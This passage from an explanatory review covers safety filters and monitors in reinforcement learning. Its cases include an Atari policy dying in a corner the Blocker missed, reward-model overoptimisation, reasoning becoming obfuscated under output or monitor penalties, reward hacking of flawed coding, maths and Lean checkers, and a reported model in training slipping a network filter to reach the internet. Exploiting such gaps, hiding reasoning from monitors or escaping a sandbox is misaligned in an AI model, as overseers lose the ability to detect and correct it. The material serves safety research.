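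The navigation task gave the opposite result. An obstacle always lies between the robot and its goal, so the best route runs close to the unsafe region. With *w* = 2, A2C's return fell from −19 to −56 and interventions rose from 57 to 100. The researchers attribute the poor returns partly to the difficulty of weighing the task against safety, but this does not explain why penalising interventions would lead to more of them.

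A reward penalty cannot fix the version in which the gradient passes through the filter, because the projection's zero slope cancels any gradient the critic has learned from the penalty. Markgraf and colleagues instead apply the penalty directly to the proposed action, in two ways. The first adds the squared distance to the policy's own loss, which pulls proposals back only to the edge of the safe set. The second, which they introduce, trains another critic to predict future penalties from the proposed action, and can also pull the policy into the interior of the set. With the better of the two methods for each task, TD3 did at least as well as with a blocked gradient and a reward penalty.

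(For A2C, the second critic should give the same results as a reward penalty. It did on three tasks, but the figures for the building task differ. The results for that task also repeat a column of TD3 figures digit for digit, so they may contain a copying error.)

As in the three-output example, none of these penalties applies to an action that passes through a gap. In the example with a gap between 3 and 3.5, a sound filter would penalise those proposals by between 4 and 6.25. The actual filter doesn't penalise them, so adding the penalty increases the advantage of the gap. For the random policy, it raises the pressure on the mean from 0.22 to 0.79.

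The policy nevertheless moves towards the safe set at first, because the penalty on blocked proposals changes the gradient by about −2.2 if the gap is closed. A policy that already proposes mostly gap actions incurs almost no penalty, but would incur one if it moved slightly to either side, so the penalty that can keep other policies away from a gap can also hold this one inside it.

### Policies that depend on the filter

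Action aliasing also helps explain why some policies perform badly once engineers remove the filter. Suppose the reward is *e* instead of −*e*², so the best safe action is 1. The filter changes proposals of 2 and 50 to 1, so all three proposals get the same reward and training does not favour 1. Without the filter, the system executes the proposal unchanged, and the three proposals have very different effects.

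*Safety Filtering While Training* measured this effect in quadrotor experiments by testing each policy with and without the filter. The weight of the penalty on corrections is *α*.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Behind the filter, *α* = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Behind the filter, *α* = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Behind the filter, *α* = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
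| Behind the filter, *α* = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy with the highest return behind the filter lost 85% of that return when the researchers removed the filter. A penalty ten times as large eliminated this loss on average and lowered return by about 3 points, but results without the filter then varied widely. Every policy in the study violated constraints without the filter, so the larger penalty did not make the policy safe on its own.

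*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) compared several filters and algorithms and concluded that training with a filter always risks making the policy dependent on it. Algorithms that learn only from their current policy's behaviour benefited more from such training than those that reuse older data.

PPO received only its own proposals and the resulting rewards and states, but with a small penalty it learned behaviour that worked almost exclusively with the filter in place. This dependence shows how far a policy can adapt to a filter without differentiating through it, though it is not optimisation pressure in the sense used here.

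### Masking invalid actions

Game-playing systems often use a different kind of exact filter, called invalid-action masking. In a strategy game, most actions are illegal at any given moment. The mask replaces the logit of each illegal action with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, which makes the action's probability practically zero. Because this happens before the policy samples an action, training differentiates through the mask.

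*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally likely actions. If the policy samples the first action and receives a reward of 1, the gradients for the four logits are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If the mask removes the third action, they become 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The masked logit gets zero gradient, and the result is still the correct policy gradient for the masked policy.

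They then trained PPO to harvest resources in a simplified strategy game on maps of four sizes, with four seeds per setting. With masking, the average return was 40 on every map. With a penalty for invalid actions instead, the best setting also reached 40 on the smallest map, but no setting exceeded 1 on the larger ones. On those maps, a negative penalty usually taught the policy to avoid invalid actions, but the policy explored too little to find much reward.

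A variant drew actions from the masked probabilities but calculated the update from the unmasked ones, so the masked logits received gradients. It reached similar returns, but its policy changed much more abruptly between updates and it took longer to learn on the largest map. When the researchers removed the mask after normal masked training, returns fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest, so these policies also came to depend on their filter.

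In the earlier three-output example, masking the forbidden output B makes the policy exploit the gap sooner. A's probability becomes 98.9% and C's 1.1%, which makes the average reward about 0.506. This is already above A's reward of 0.5, so C's logit rises and A's falls from the first update. C no longer becomes rarer at first, and it passes 50% after about 100 steps instead of about 400, even though B's logit receives a gradient of exactly zero throughout.

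## Experiments with a learned filter that has gaps

A learned filter, unlike the exact filters in the control experiments, usually has gaps, and its designers don't know where they are. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports an early direct test of what a policy learns behind such a filter.

The researchers chose an outcome in each of three Atari games to treat as a catastrophe and tried to train a policy that never caused it. A person watched a new policy play a slowed-down version of the game for about 4.5 hours and blocked any action that was about to cause the catastrophe. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They made it cautious, accepting that it would block some harmless actions, and used it to screen the policy's actions for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. The policy also received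 a penalty whenever the Blocker stopped it.

No gradient passed from the Blocker to the policy. The two were separate networks, and the Blocker learned only from the person's labels. In two of the games, Pong and Road Runner, the policy learned through A3C, a policy-gradient method closely related to the A2C used in the earlier experiments. The policy's input was also less detailed than the Blocker's, at 42 by 42 pixels in grey against 105 by 80 in colour.

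### Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that scores points by eating birdseed while a coyote chases it. The catastrophe was losing a life on Level 1, which the bird can easily avoid by running away. But if the bird dies at the right moment, it repeats part of Level 1, where an unskilled player scores more than on Level 2. Unfiltered policies were already known to discover this trick. The catastrophe therefore earned a reward, like output C in the three-output example, though only after the restart.

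With the Blocker in place, deaths were rare for most of the run. A few short spikes in the death rate indicate that the Blocker was missing some deaths, but the policy's reward fell during them. After about 16 million frames, the policy found a new version of the trick. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The death rate then rose almost to that of a policy with no filter. By then the policy had played 800 times as many frames as the 20,000 in the Blocker's training data.

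The spikes and the later rise both came from gaps in the filter. Using the gaps behind the spikes lowered the policy's reward, and the policy did not keep using them. Using the gap in the corner raised its reward and became its regular strategy. We would expect this from the definition of optimisation pressure.

Saunders and colleagues went back to the 20,000 frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained the Blocker.

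| Road Runner | Deaths per frame | One death every |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| Blocker before the correction | 0.002 | 500 frames |
| Blocker after the correction | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

(The 0.002 is an average over training, so it is lower than the rate after the policy found the corner.)

The result refutes the claim that a policy cannot learn to exploit a filter when no gradient passes through it, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens. The researchers describe the corner trick in one policy, though they mention that policies found different weaknesses in an even earlier Blocker. They inferred the cause from videos, and write that the unusual position "presumably fooled" the network.

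Another possible explanation is that the Blocker in this game never rejected the action it rated least dangerous, so that the policy, which had to choose again after each rejection, always had a move. If every move in the corner was fatal, one would have passed even if the Blocker had rated them all as dangerous. Either way, the filter let through fatal actions that it was meant to block, and training reinforced them.

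The late failure resembles the three-output calculation, where the probability of C fell before it rose. But it would look much the same if the policy had needed 16 million frames to find a trick that depends on timing. Telling these explanations apart would require tracking the probability of the relevant actions from the start of training.

### Why the filter held in Pong

In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle into a zone near the bottom of the screen, and the Blocker stopped every attempt. The researchers reused the Blocker, without retraining, on A3C policies with other architectures and settings, and on a policy trained with Double DQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks. They also tried it on an A3C policy that had previously earned rewards for entering the zone. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe, and the policies still mastered the game.

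Pong differs from Road Runner in two ways that could explain this. The forbidden zone is simple enough for a small network to learn from 120 examples of catastrophes, so the Blocker may have had no gaps. Entering the zone also brings no reward in the ordinary game, so a gap would have created little or no pressure. The third game, Space Invaders, is similar. The catastrophe there was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and the Blocker also stopped every one. A player could gain by firing through a slit in a barrier, but the policy did not seem to use this strategy. The filter failed only in Road Runner, where the forbidden outcome was known to increase reward and the catastrophes were the most varied, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

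An experiment could separate them by rewarding a policy for entering the Pong zone throughout its training behind the Blocker. The zone-seeking policy comes close, but it learned to enter the zone before the Blocker was in place. It shows that the Blocker could stop a policy already inclined to enter the zone, which is an easier test than withstanding a long search for a gap.

The Pong experiments also show that a policy keeps testing a filter even when it has nothing to gain. A comparison policy that received the penalty without being blocked never stopped causing catastrophes, although the penalty was larger than anything it could earn in an episode. Saunders and colleagues' explanation is that a policy stops receiving the penalty once it avoids the action, so later updates can make it forget what the penalty taught it. Even after a policy had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing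 a catastrophic action at the critical moment varied between one in a billion and 0.3. With the Blocker in place, such a policy attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned learning off and made the policy always choose its most probable action.

### Patches and what lies next to them

AI safety researchers call a pattern like the one in Road Runner the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. If a system searches for high-scoring options and someone forbids the highest-scoring one, the system will tend to settle on a similar option just outside the ban. The argument applies when the system selects options by their results, there are too many similar options for anyone to list, and the designers can't specify exactly what they want. Pong's zone doesn't meet the second condition, because one rule about the paddle's height covers every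 case. Road Runner meets all three better, because the bird can die in many places and at many moments.

As this argument predicts, the policy lost one way of profiting from death and found another. It is doubtful that the new way was the *nearest*. It had the same payoff as the old one, but it took place in an unusual part of the screen, and nobody measured which unblocked option was closest. Saunders and colleagues describe the process as a random search for inputs that the Blocker misclassifies. Such a search finds whichever profitable gap the policy happens to reach first and often enough, which could be far from the original behaviour.

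A hopeful reply to the problem is that a system could treat the bans as examples and infer the intention behind them. A cleaning robot that is told not to break white vases, and later not to break blue ones, might conclude that it should leave all vases intact. This works only if the intended rule is easier for the system to learn than the narrow one.

The Road Runner policy is a poor test of this reply, which concerns systems designed to infer a rule from examples. Its penalties for blocked attempts to die gave it examples, and it did not end up avoiding death in general, but it was trained to get a high score, not to infer what the penalties were for. The Blocker is a better test because its whole task was to infer a rule from a person's decisions. It succeeded in Pong. In Road Runner, it inferred a rule with a serious gap, partly because some labels were wrong. Correcting those labels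 without collecting new frames removed 95% of the deaths. Inference from examples can therefore work much better than a faulty first attempt suggests, but one death every 10,000 frames is still far from the goal of none. Road Runner is stronger evidence for the problem than for the reply, mostly because it tested the problem more directly.

### Later measurements of filter errors

More recent experiments have counted the failures of learned filters during training. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, simulated cars had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting walls or pillars. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and checked that the car could still stop safely. Another used a neural network to estimate how safe the current state was. Over five runs per task, the first filter allowed no violations. The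 second allowed some, which the paper attributes to approximation error, but fewer than occurred with either of two baselines that had no filter.

The experiment with the learned filter showed no Road Runner-style collapse, but the filter's gaps did not benefit the car, because a violation ended the episode and the car lost any later reward. The researchers also tried several thresholds for the filter and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations, so its record looks somewhat better than it would with a threshold chosen without testing.

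*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a policy does gain reward by using a gap in the filter. The filter, called a shield, estimates the probability of each transition from the policy's own experience. It normally blocks an action if the estimated risk of an accident within a fixed number of steps, the lookahead, exceeds 5%. The policy uses Q-learning and also receives a penalty for accidents. In the crossroads environment, the policy chooses between a safe road and a riskier one with higher reward, then follows that road for 100 steps. In the gravity environment, it collects rewards at checkpoints close to a gravity well. Each figure is a mean over 100 training runs.

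| Lookahead (steps) | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

A weaker filter would let more accidents through even if the policy didn't adapt to it, so the gravity figures alone don't prove that it did. The crossroads figures are clearer evidence, because the safe road was open at every lookahead, but the policy took the risky road whenever the shield allowed it, since its reward was almost twice as high. These gaps came from a short lookahead, so even a shield with a perfect model of the environment could have them.

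Another environment, in which an aircraft must avoid a second plane, shows how errors in the learned model can favour the policy. The policy behind the learned shield earned slightly more than one behind a shield with the true probabilities, by taking slightly more risk. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the policy visits profitable states more often, so the shield has more data about them. Because the shield uses worst-case estimates wherever it is uncertain, it rates these states as safer than unexplored ones. The policy thus influences the filter through the data it generates, and a stop-gradient would not prevent this.

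In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) directly measured errors of this kind in cost critics, networks that predict how much harm will follow from an action. At intervals during training, they compared the critics' predictions with the average cost over 1,000 episodes and found that the critics consistently underestimated the cost.

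Even if a critic's cost estimate for each action is right on average, its estimate for the action it favours will tend to be too low, because that action is chosen for having the lowest of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 12 only when both are 12, which happens a quarter of the time, so on average it is 9. These experiments do not test a stop-gradient, because the policy trained on the critic's estimates with no filter blocking the gradient. But the arithmetic does not depend on gradients, so it applies to any system that picks the option its filter rates safest.

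Many papers report only how much a learned filter reduces violations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), a critic trained in advance kept violations near zero, while one that learned alongside the policy reduced the total by 87% and 83% compared with two baselines. These percentages combine early and late violations, so on their own they could hide a rise like the one in Road Runner. *RECREG* (2026) instead addresses the policy's incentive. Its policy update takes safety into account, whereas the policy in Recovery RL only maximises reward behind a learned safety critic. According to the paper, this difference matters when reward and safety conflict.

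### Repairing a filter repeatedly

If training keeps finding gaps, the obvious response is to keep closing them. Saunders and colleagues suggest further periods of human oversight as the policy's behaviour changes, but their estimate of the cost is discouraging. The time a person needs is

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the policy had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Examples become common again after a policy starts to exploit a gap, but by then the catastrophes are happening. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says it would be better to train the blocker beforehand, or to have the system recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for feedback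 only then.

Brorholt and colleagues automated the repairs by recalculating the shield from new data at regular intervals, but more frequent repairs did not reliably help. In the aircraft environment, the final policy was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes when the shield was updated every 250 episodes, but in only 7.0% when it was updated every 2,000. In the gravity environment, the final policy was unsafe in 0.0% of episodes with updates every 250 episodes and in 8.2% with updates every 2,000, though the policy with more frequent updates earned a negative reward.

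Each repair also gives the policy a new filter to adapt to. In three of the five environments, updates to the shield temporarily lowered the policy's reward, which recovered as the policy adjusted. The same adjustment can lead the policy to another gap, much as Ofria's digital organisms evolved a way around his improved screening test.

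## Language models trained against reward models and monitors

The Blocker in the Atari experiments either passed an action or stopped it. Developers of language models more often train a policy against a network that returns a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The policy then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

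Standard training uses this score as a plain number in the policy-gradient update and never differentiates the reward model, so a stop-gradient there would change nothing. The reward model doesn't block any outputs, but its errors act like gaps in a filter, because an answer it overrates is in the same position as output C. The optimisation pressure on the reward model is the difference between the update with its actual scores and the update with scores that match what the designers want.

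### The true score rises, then falls

Measuring this pressure requires a true score to compare with, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights to judge 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90% of those judgements. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

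The proxy's score kept rising with both methods, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the initial policy and the optimised one. The gain in gold score, *R*, followed two different curves:

best-of-n: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) for best-of-n and at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. For example, with the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at *d* = 2, where choosing among about 147 answers gains one standard deviation of the gold score. Choosing among 60,000 answers would gain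 only 0.66 standard deviations.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to *n* = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is less reliable because its slope is infinite at *d* = 0, so it can't be right very close to that point.

Both methods exploited the proxy without using its gradient. If answers had been selected by gold score, drawing more of them could not have lowered the average gold score, so the proxy's errors must have caused the fall.

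Ordinary noise in the proxy would not be enough to cause it. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then each point gained on the proxy brings, on average, this much gold score:

variance of the gold score ÷ (variance of the gold score + variance of the noise)

With equal variances, that is half a point. The policy's true reward rises by less than its proxy score, but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has some other distribution or a different kind of error is involved. A few answers with proxy scores that are far too high would make the true reward fall, and if such answers are rare, finding them takes strong optimisation.

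Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy, with almost the same difference between proxy and gold scores. A penalty on divergence from the initial policy worked like stopping early, because it kept the policy closer to where it started but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

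### How much optimisation the data can support

Overoptimisation also appears without a separate reward model. "Direct alignment" methods train the policy directly on preference pairs, so they have no scoring network to put a stop-gradient on. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true score in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for the policy's tendency to write longer answers did not prevent the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

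Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the gold rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*. With *M* comparisons and a limit *K* on the divergence from the base policy, the average gain in gold reward is then at most

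*σ* √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

Both the divergence and the number of comparisons limit the gain. A divergence of *K* allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of *e*ᴷ random answers, and the best of *N* normal draws is about *σ*√(2 log *N*) above average. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* different answers, and choosing among the rest gains nothing on average because the data contain no information about them. Once *K* passes the logarithm in the formula, the data contain no more information to guide further optimisation.

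This explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it falls. In the same model, an ideal proxy would give each answer its average gold reward given the comparisons. Any policy's expected proxy reward would then equal its expected gold reward, so optimising harder would not lower the expected gold reward. A fall therefore means the trained proxy systematically overrates some of the answers that optimisation selects.

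To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and selected from up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log *M* and 57.1% for *M*. The exact shape is uncertain because the first two fits are so close. When they drew the labels at random, so that a third disagreed with the gold model's ranking, log *M* fit slightly better than √log *M* for that proxy.

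On either version, more data helps slowly, because √log *M* grows by only 40% as *M* goes from 600 to 300,000. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers similar to soft best-of-n, and did not train a policy. In both this study and the 2022 one, the gold standard was itself a model, so neither measured what people would have preferred.

### Penalties on the answer that change the reasoning

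Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. A monitor can read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour that the answer does not reveal. OpenAI found in 2025 that training a model against such a monitor can produce misbehaviour that the monitor does not detect in the reasoning. It proposed training only against monitors that see the final output.

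*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reasoning can change even then. Write *x* for the prompt, *z* for the reasoning and *o* for the final output. The output earns a task reward *T*(*o*) and incurs a penalty *P*(*o*) if the output monitor objects. The policy draws the reasoning first and the output second, so the log-probability of the whole text is a sum of two parts, and the policy gradient is

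∇*J* = *E*[ (*T*(*o*) − *P*(*o*)) × (∇log *π*(*z* | *x*; *θ*) + ∇log *π*(*o* | *x*, *z*; *θ*)) ]

Multiplying out gives the penalty's own contribution:

−*E*[ *P*(*o*) ∇log *π*(*z* | *x*; *θ*) ] − *E*[ *P*(*o*) ∇log *π*(*o* | *x*, *z*; *θ*) ]

The left-hand term updates the probability of the reasoning according to a penalty on the output, which depends on that reasoning. Suppose a model that breaks a rule mentions the violation in its reasoning half the time. The output monitor flags 80% of the outputs that follow such a mention and 40% of the others, and each flag carries a penalty of 1, so the average penalty is 0.6. By the rule from the three-output example, the logit for mentioning the violation changes by 0.5 × (−0.8 + 0.6) = −0.1, and the logit for leaving it out changes by +0.1. Training therefore makes the model mention the violation less often, even though the penalty is computed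 only from the output. Drori and colleagues call this conditional feedback spillover.

The right-hand term updates the probability of the output by changing the weights *θ*, which also produce the reasoning. A model that learns to leave something out of its answers may therefore come to leave it out of everything it writes, including its reasoning. This is called parametric feedback spillover.

Each mechanism has its own remedy. "Reward targeting" deletes the left-hand term, so the reasoning gets credit only for the task reward. "Mind and face" uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so the right-hand term changes only the second model's weights. With both in place, the penalty can affect the reasoning only indirectly, if the changed outputs earn a different task reward. Reward targeting removes part of the score-function gradient, so the update no longer follows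 the gradient of the total reward. A stop-gradient on the monitor would have no effect, because no gradient passes through it.

### Three tests of the spillover

Drori and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty in three settings, averaging over 10 runs. They designed the settings so that the behaviour the check was meant to detect was useful or necessary for the task. They also applied the same check to the reasoning but never used that result in training.

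In one experiment, a model with 8 billion weights submitted answers through a program that also contained the correct answer, and reading the answer from the program was the only reliable way to succeed. One version of the penalty applied when the output contained the word "verifier", and another applied when a language model judged that the output discussed reading the program's code. With either penalty, the model still submitted the right answer almost every time, but its reasoning less often mentioned reading the answer from the program. Using the two remedies together removed this drop completely and kept the reward high.

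In another experiment, a model with 14 billion weights had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalised for writing the fully expanded derivative in its output. The expanded form disappeared from its reasoning as well. With both remedies, most of it came back at the same training reward. This is good evidence of spillover but not of concealment, because the check is for writing the expanded form, and a model whose text doesn't contain that form has actually stopped writing it.

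In the last experiment, a model with 4 billion weights answered questions whose correct answers were random, with a hint that revealed the answer. When the model was penalised for mentioning the hint in its output, its reasoning mentioned the hint much less often, although the model still used it. Here, each remedy alone kept the reasoning informative but lowered the reward, and with both, the reward was close to zero.

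These results are compatible with earlier work, which had found that models have trouble hiding their reasoning when they need to write it down to solve the task. The reasoning that disappeared from the text was reasoning the model could do without writing it down. Sometimes the text described one method when the model had clearly used another.

The check on the reasoning was under no optimisation pressure, as defined here, in any of these runs. Its score was not part of the reward, so a flawless check would have led to the same updates. It became less useful because training changed the text it examined.

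### Reasoning that becomes less informative without a monitor

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning can also become less informative when training penalises neither the reasoning nor the output for revealing misbehaviour.

They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *Y* be the property that a monitor should detect, such as whether the output cheats. The benefit of the reasoning, *δ*, is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads it minus that of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. They prove that

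0 ≤ *δ* ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*))

where *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the mutual information between the property and the reasoning, given the prompt. If it is 0.005, the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. This is only an upper limit. A real monitor may do worse because it can't work out from the reasoning what the model is about to do, or because it wouldn't recognise the misbehaviour even if it knew.

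Anwar and colleagues trained models with 7 billion weights on three tasks, each with a flaw in the reward. In the coding task, the reward checked only two tests that the model could see, so code written just for those tests would pass. In the mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. In the formalisation task, the model had to translate theorems into the formal language Lean, but the reward checked only whether the result compiled, and even an empty statement compiles. The researchers encouraged the models to try exploiting the flaws in the first two tasks, using training examples for coding and hints for mathematics. A monitor of the same size read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the model was cheating.

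When training used the task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply in mathematics and formalisation. The models wrote reasoning that looked genuine, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that exploited the flaw. The task reward depended only on the output, so training did not reward consistency between the reasoning and the output.

When the researchers added a reward for reasoning that the monitor judged honest, the monitor's accuracy fell further, this time in all three tasks. In the coding task, the model cheated less for about 400 steps, then went back to cheating once its reasoning had changed enough to get past the monitor. As in Road Runner, the filter would have seemed to work if measured early.

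In the runs with the task reward alone, the monitor was under no optimisation pressure but still became less accurate. A drop in accuracy during training is therefore not enough to show that training exploited the monitor. The relevant measure is how much further accuracy falls than in these baseline runs.

### A reward for informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues also tried a reward that needs no labels for cheating. The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt. For each attempt, the method takes the probability of the output given its own reasoning, divides it by the average probability of that output given the reasoning from all 16 attempts, and takes the logarithm. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other 15, the average is about 0.144 and the logarithm is about 1.7. If the output is equally likely after all 16, the logarithm is 0,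 because the reasoning does not help predict the output. The method then divides the result by the output's length, rescales it and caps it.

With this reward added to the other two, the coding model stopped cheating and the mathematics model never started cheating. In the formalisation task, cheating fell substantially but did not stop. The researchers also had a language model rate how completely the reasoning explained each answer, on a scale from 0 to 4.

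| Rewards used in training | Coding | Mathematics | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The middle row shows that such ratings can mislead. In coding and mathematics, rewarding the model for the monitor's approval made its reasoning look more complete but made the monitor less accurate. Ratings of how easy the reasoning was to follow were close to 4 in every case, so they would not have revealed the problem either.

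A model might also be able to exploit the mutual-information reward by copying the answer into its reasoning, which would make the output predictable without explaining it. To test for this, the researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on difficult science questions and varied how much they told the model in the prompt about the grading. The answer appeared at least twice in 3.8% of its reasoning texts with an ordinary prompt, in 55.1% when the prompt explained that predictable answers earned more reward, and in 26.0% when the prompt described the exact calculation and how to exploit it.

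Anwar and colleagues consider the amount of gaming low because a judge found a deliberate attempt in only about 1% of cases and the measured information changed little. But the copying deserves more weight than they give it. With the detailed prompt and only the task reward, 2.0% of the texts contained repeated copies, so most of the increase to 26.0% came from the new reward, not the prompt. Training therefore puts pressure on this gap, at least in a model that knows about it, though the effect over 500 steps was modest.

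### Accidental grading in production

Training runs at AI companies are much larger than these experiments, and outsiders know little about them. Some evidence comes from OpenAI, which mistakenly gave graders (language models whose scores feed into the reward) access to the reasoning of several models during part of their training. OpenAI found the mistake with a system that scans for such errors and published an analysis of the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses that analysis. It also reports that Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models.

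OpenAI argued that little harm had resulted. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on their scores, and a measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on that measure. The reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the mistake had caused.

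The remaining concern is that these measurements could miss rare effects. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If, in one in a thousand of those, the model's reasoning mentioned a harmful aim and the grader lowered the reward, that would be about one training episode in 67,000. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Neither the average scores nor the general measure would show this, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning such aims.

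Whether the model would learn this depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI has not disclosed. A rare difference in reward changes the model only slightly in each update, but the changes add up. The reviewer estimates that an influence on the reward one ten-thousandth as large might need ten thousand times as many episodes to have the same effect, but production training may be large enough for that. OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. Most involved more affected samples than the accident did, and they found little change, but they examined other properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. The reviewer estimates a chance of about 3% that the accident suppressed mentions of harmful aims or similar warning signs.

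Redwood Research also warns against focusing too much on accidental grading of the reasoning. Spillover from grading outputs, or training on text written by earlier models, could plausibly damage the reasoning more than a small amount of accidental grading would.

### What laboratories do now

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is acceptably safe. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, penalising attempts to exploit the training environment, and checking whether models recognise that they are being tested. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

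Hiding the reasoning from the graders stops them from rewarding or penalising it directly. Both forms of spillover can still occur, because the graders still score outputs, and so can the decline that Anwar and colleagues saw with the task reward alone. These effects have to be measured during training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that it evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before deployment. It also now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models search for ways out of the training environment.

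According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a model in training at OpenAI got past a network filter and reached the live internet in September 2026.

This single event can't establish that the policy learned to exploit a gap. A capable model may try an unusual route to its goal the first time it meets an obstacle, even if it has never been rewarded for doing so. If engineers then discard the episode before the next update, the episode doesn't reinforce the behaviour. The timing is also weak evidence, because if the chance of such an event had been constant throughout training, a single one would still have had a 50% chance of falling in the second half.

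Better evidence would come from checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. Suppose engineers gave an early and a late checkpoint the same 10,000 tasks behind the same filter, in an isolated copy of the environment. If the early checkpoint had no passes and the late one had one, the difference would be almost no evidence of a change. One early pass and ten late ones would be much stronger evidence, because if the pass rate had not changed, a split at least that lopsided towards the late checkpoint would occur less than 1% of the time.

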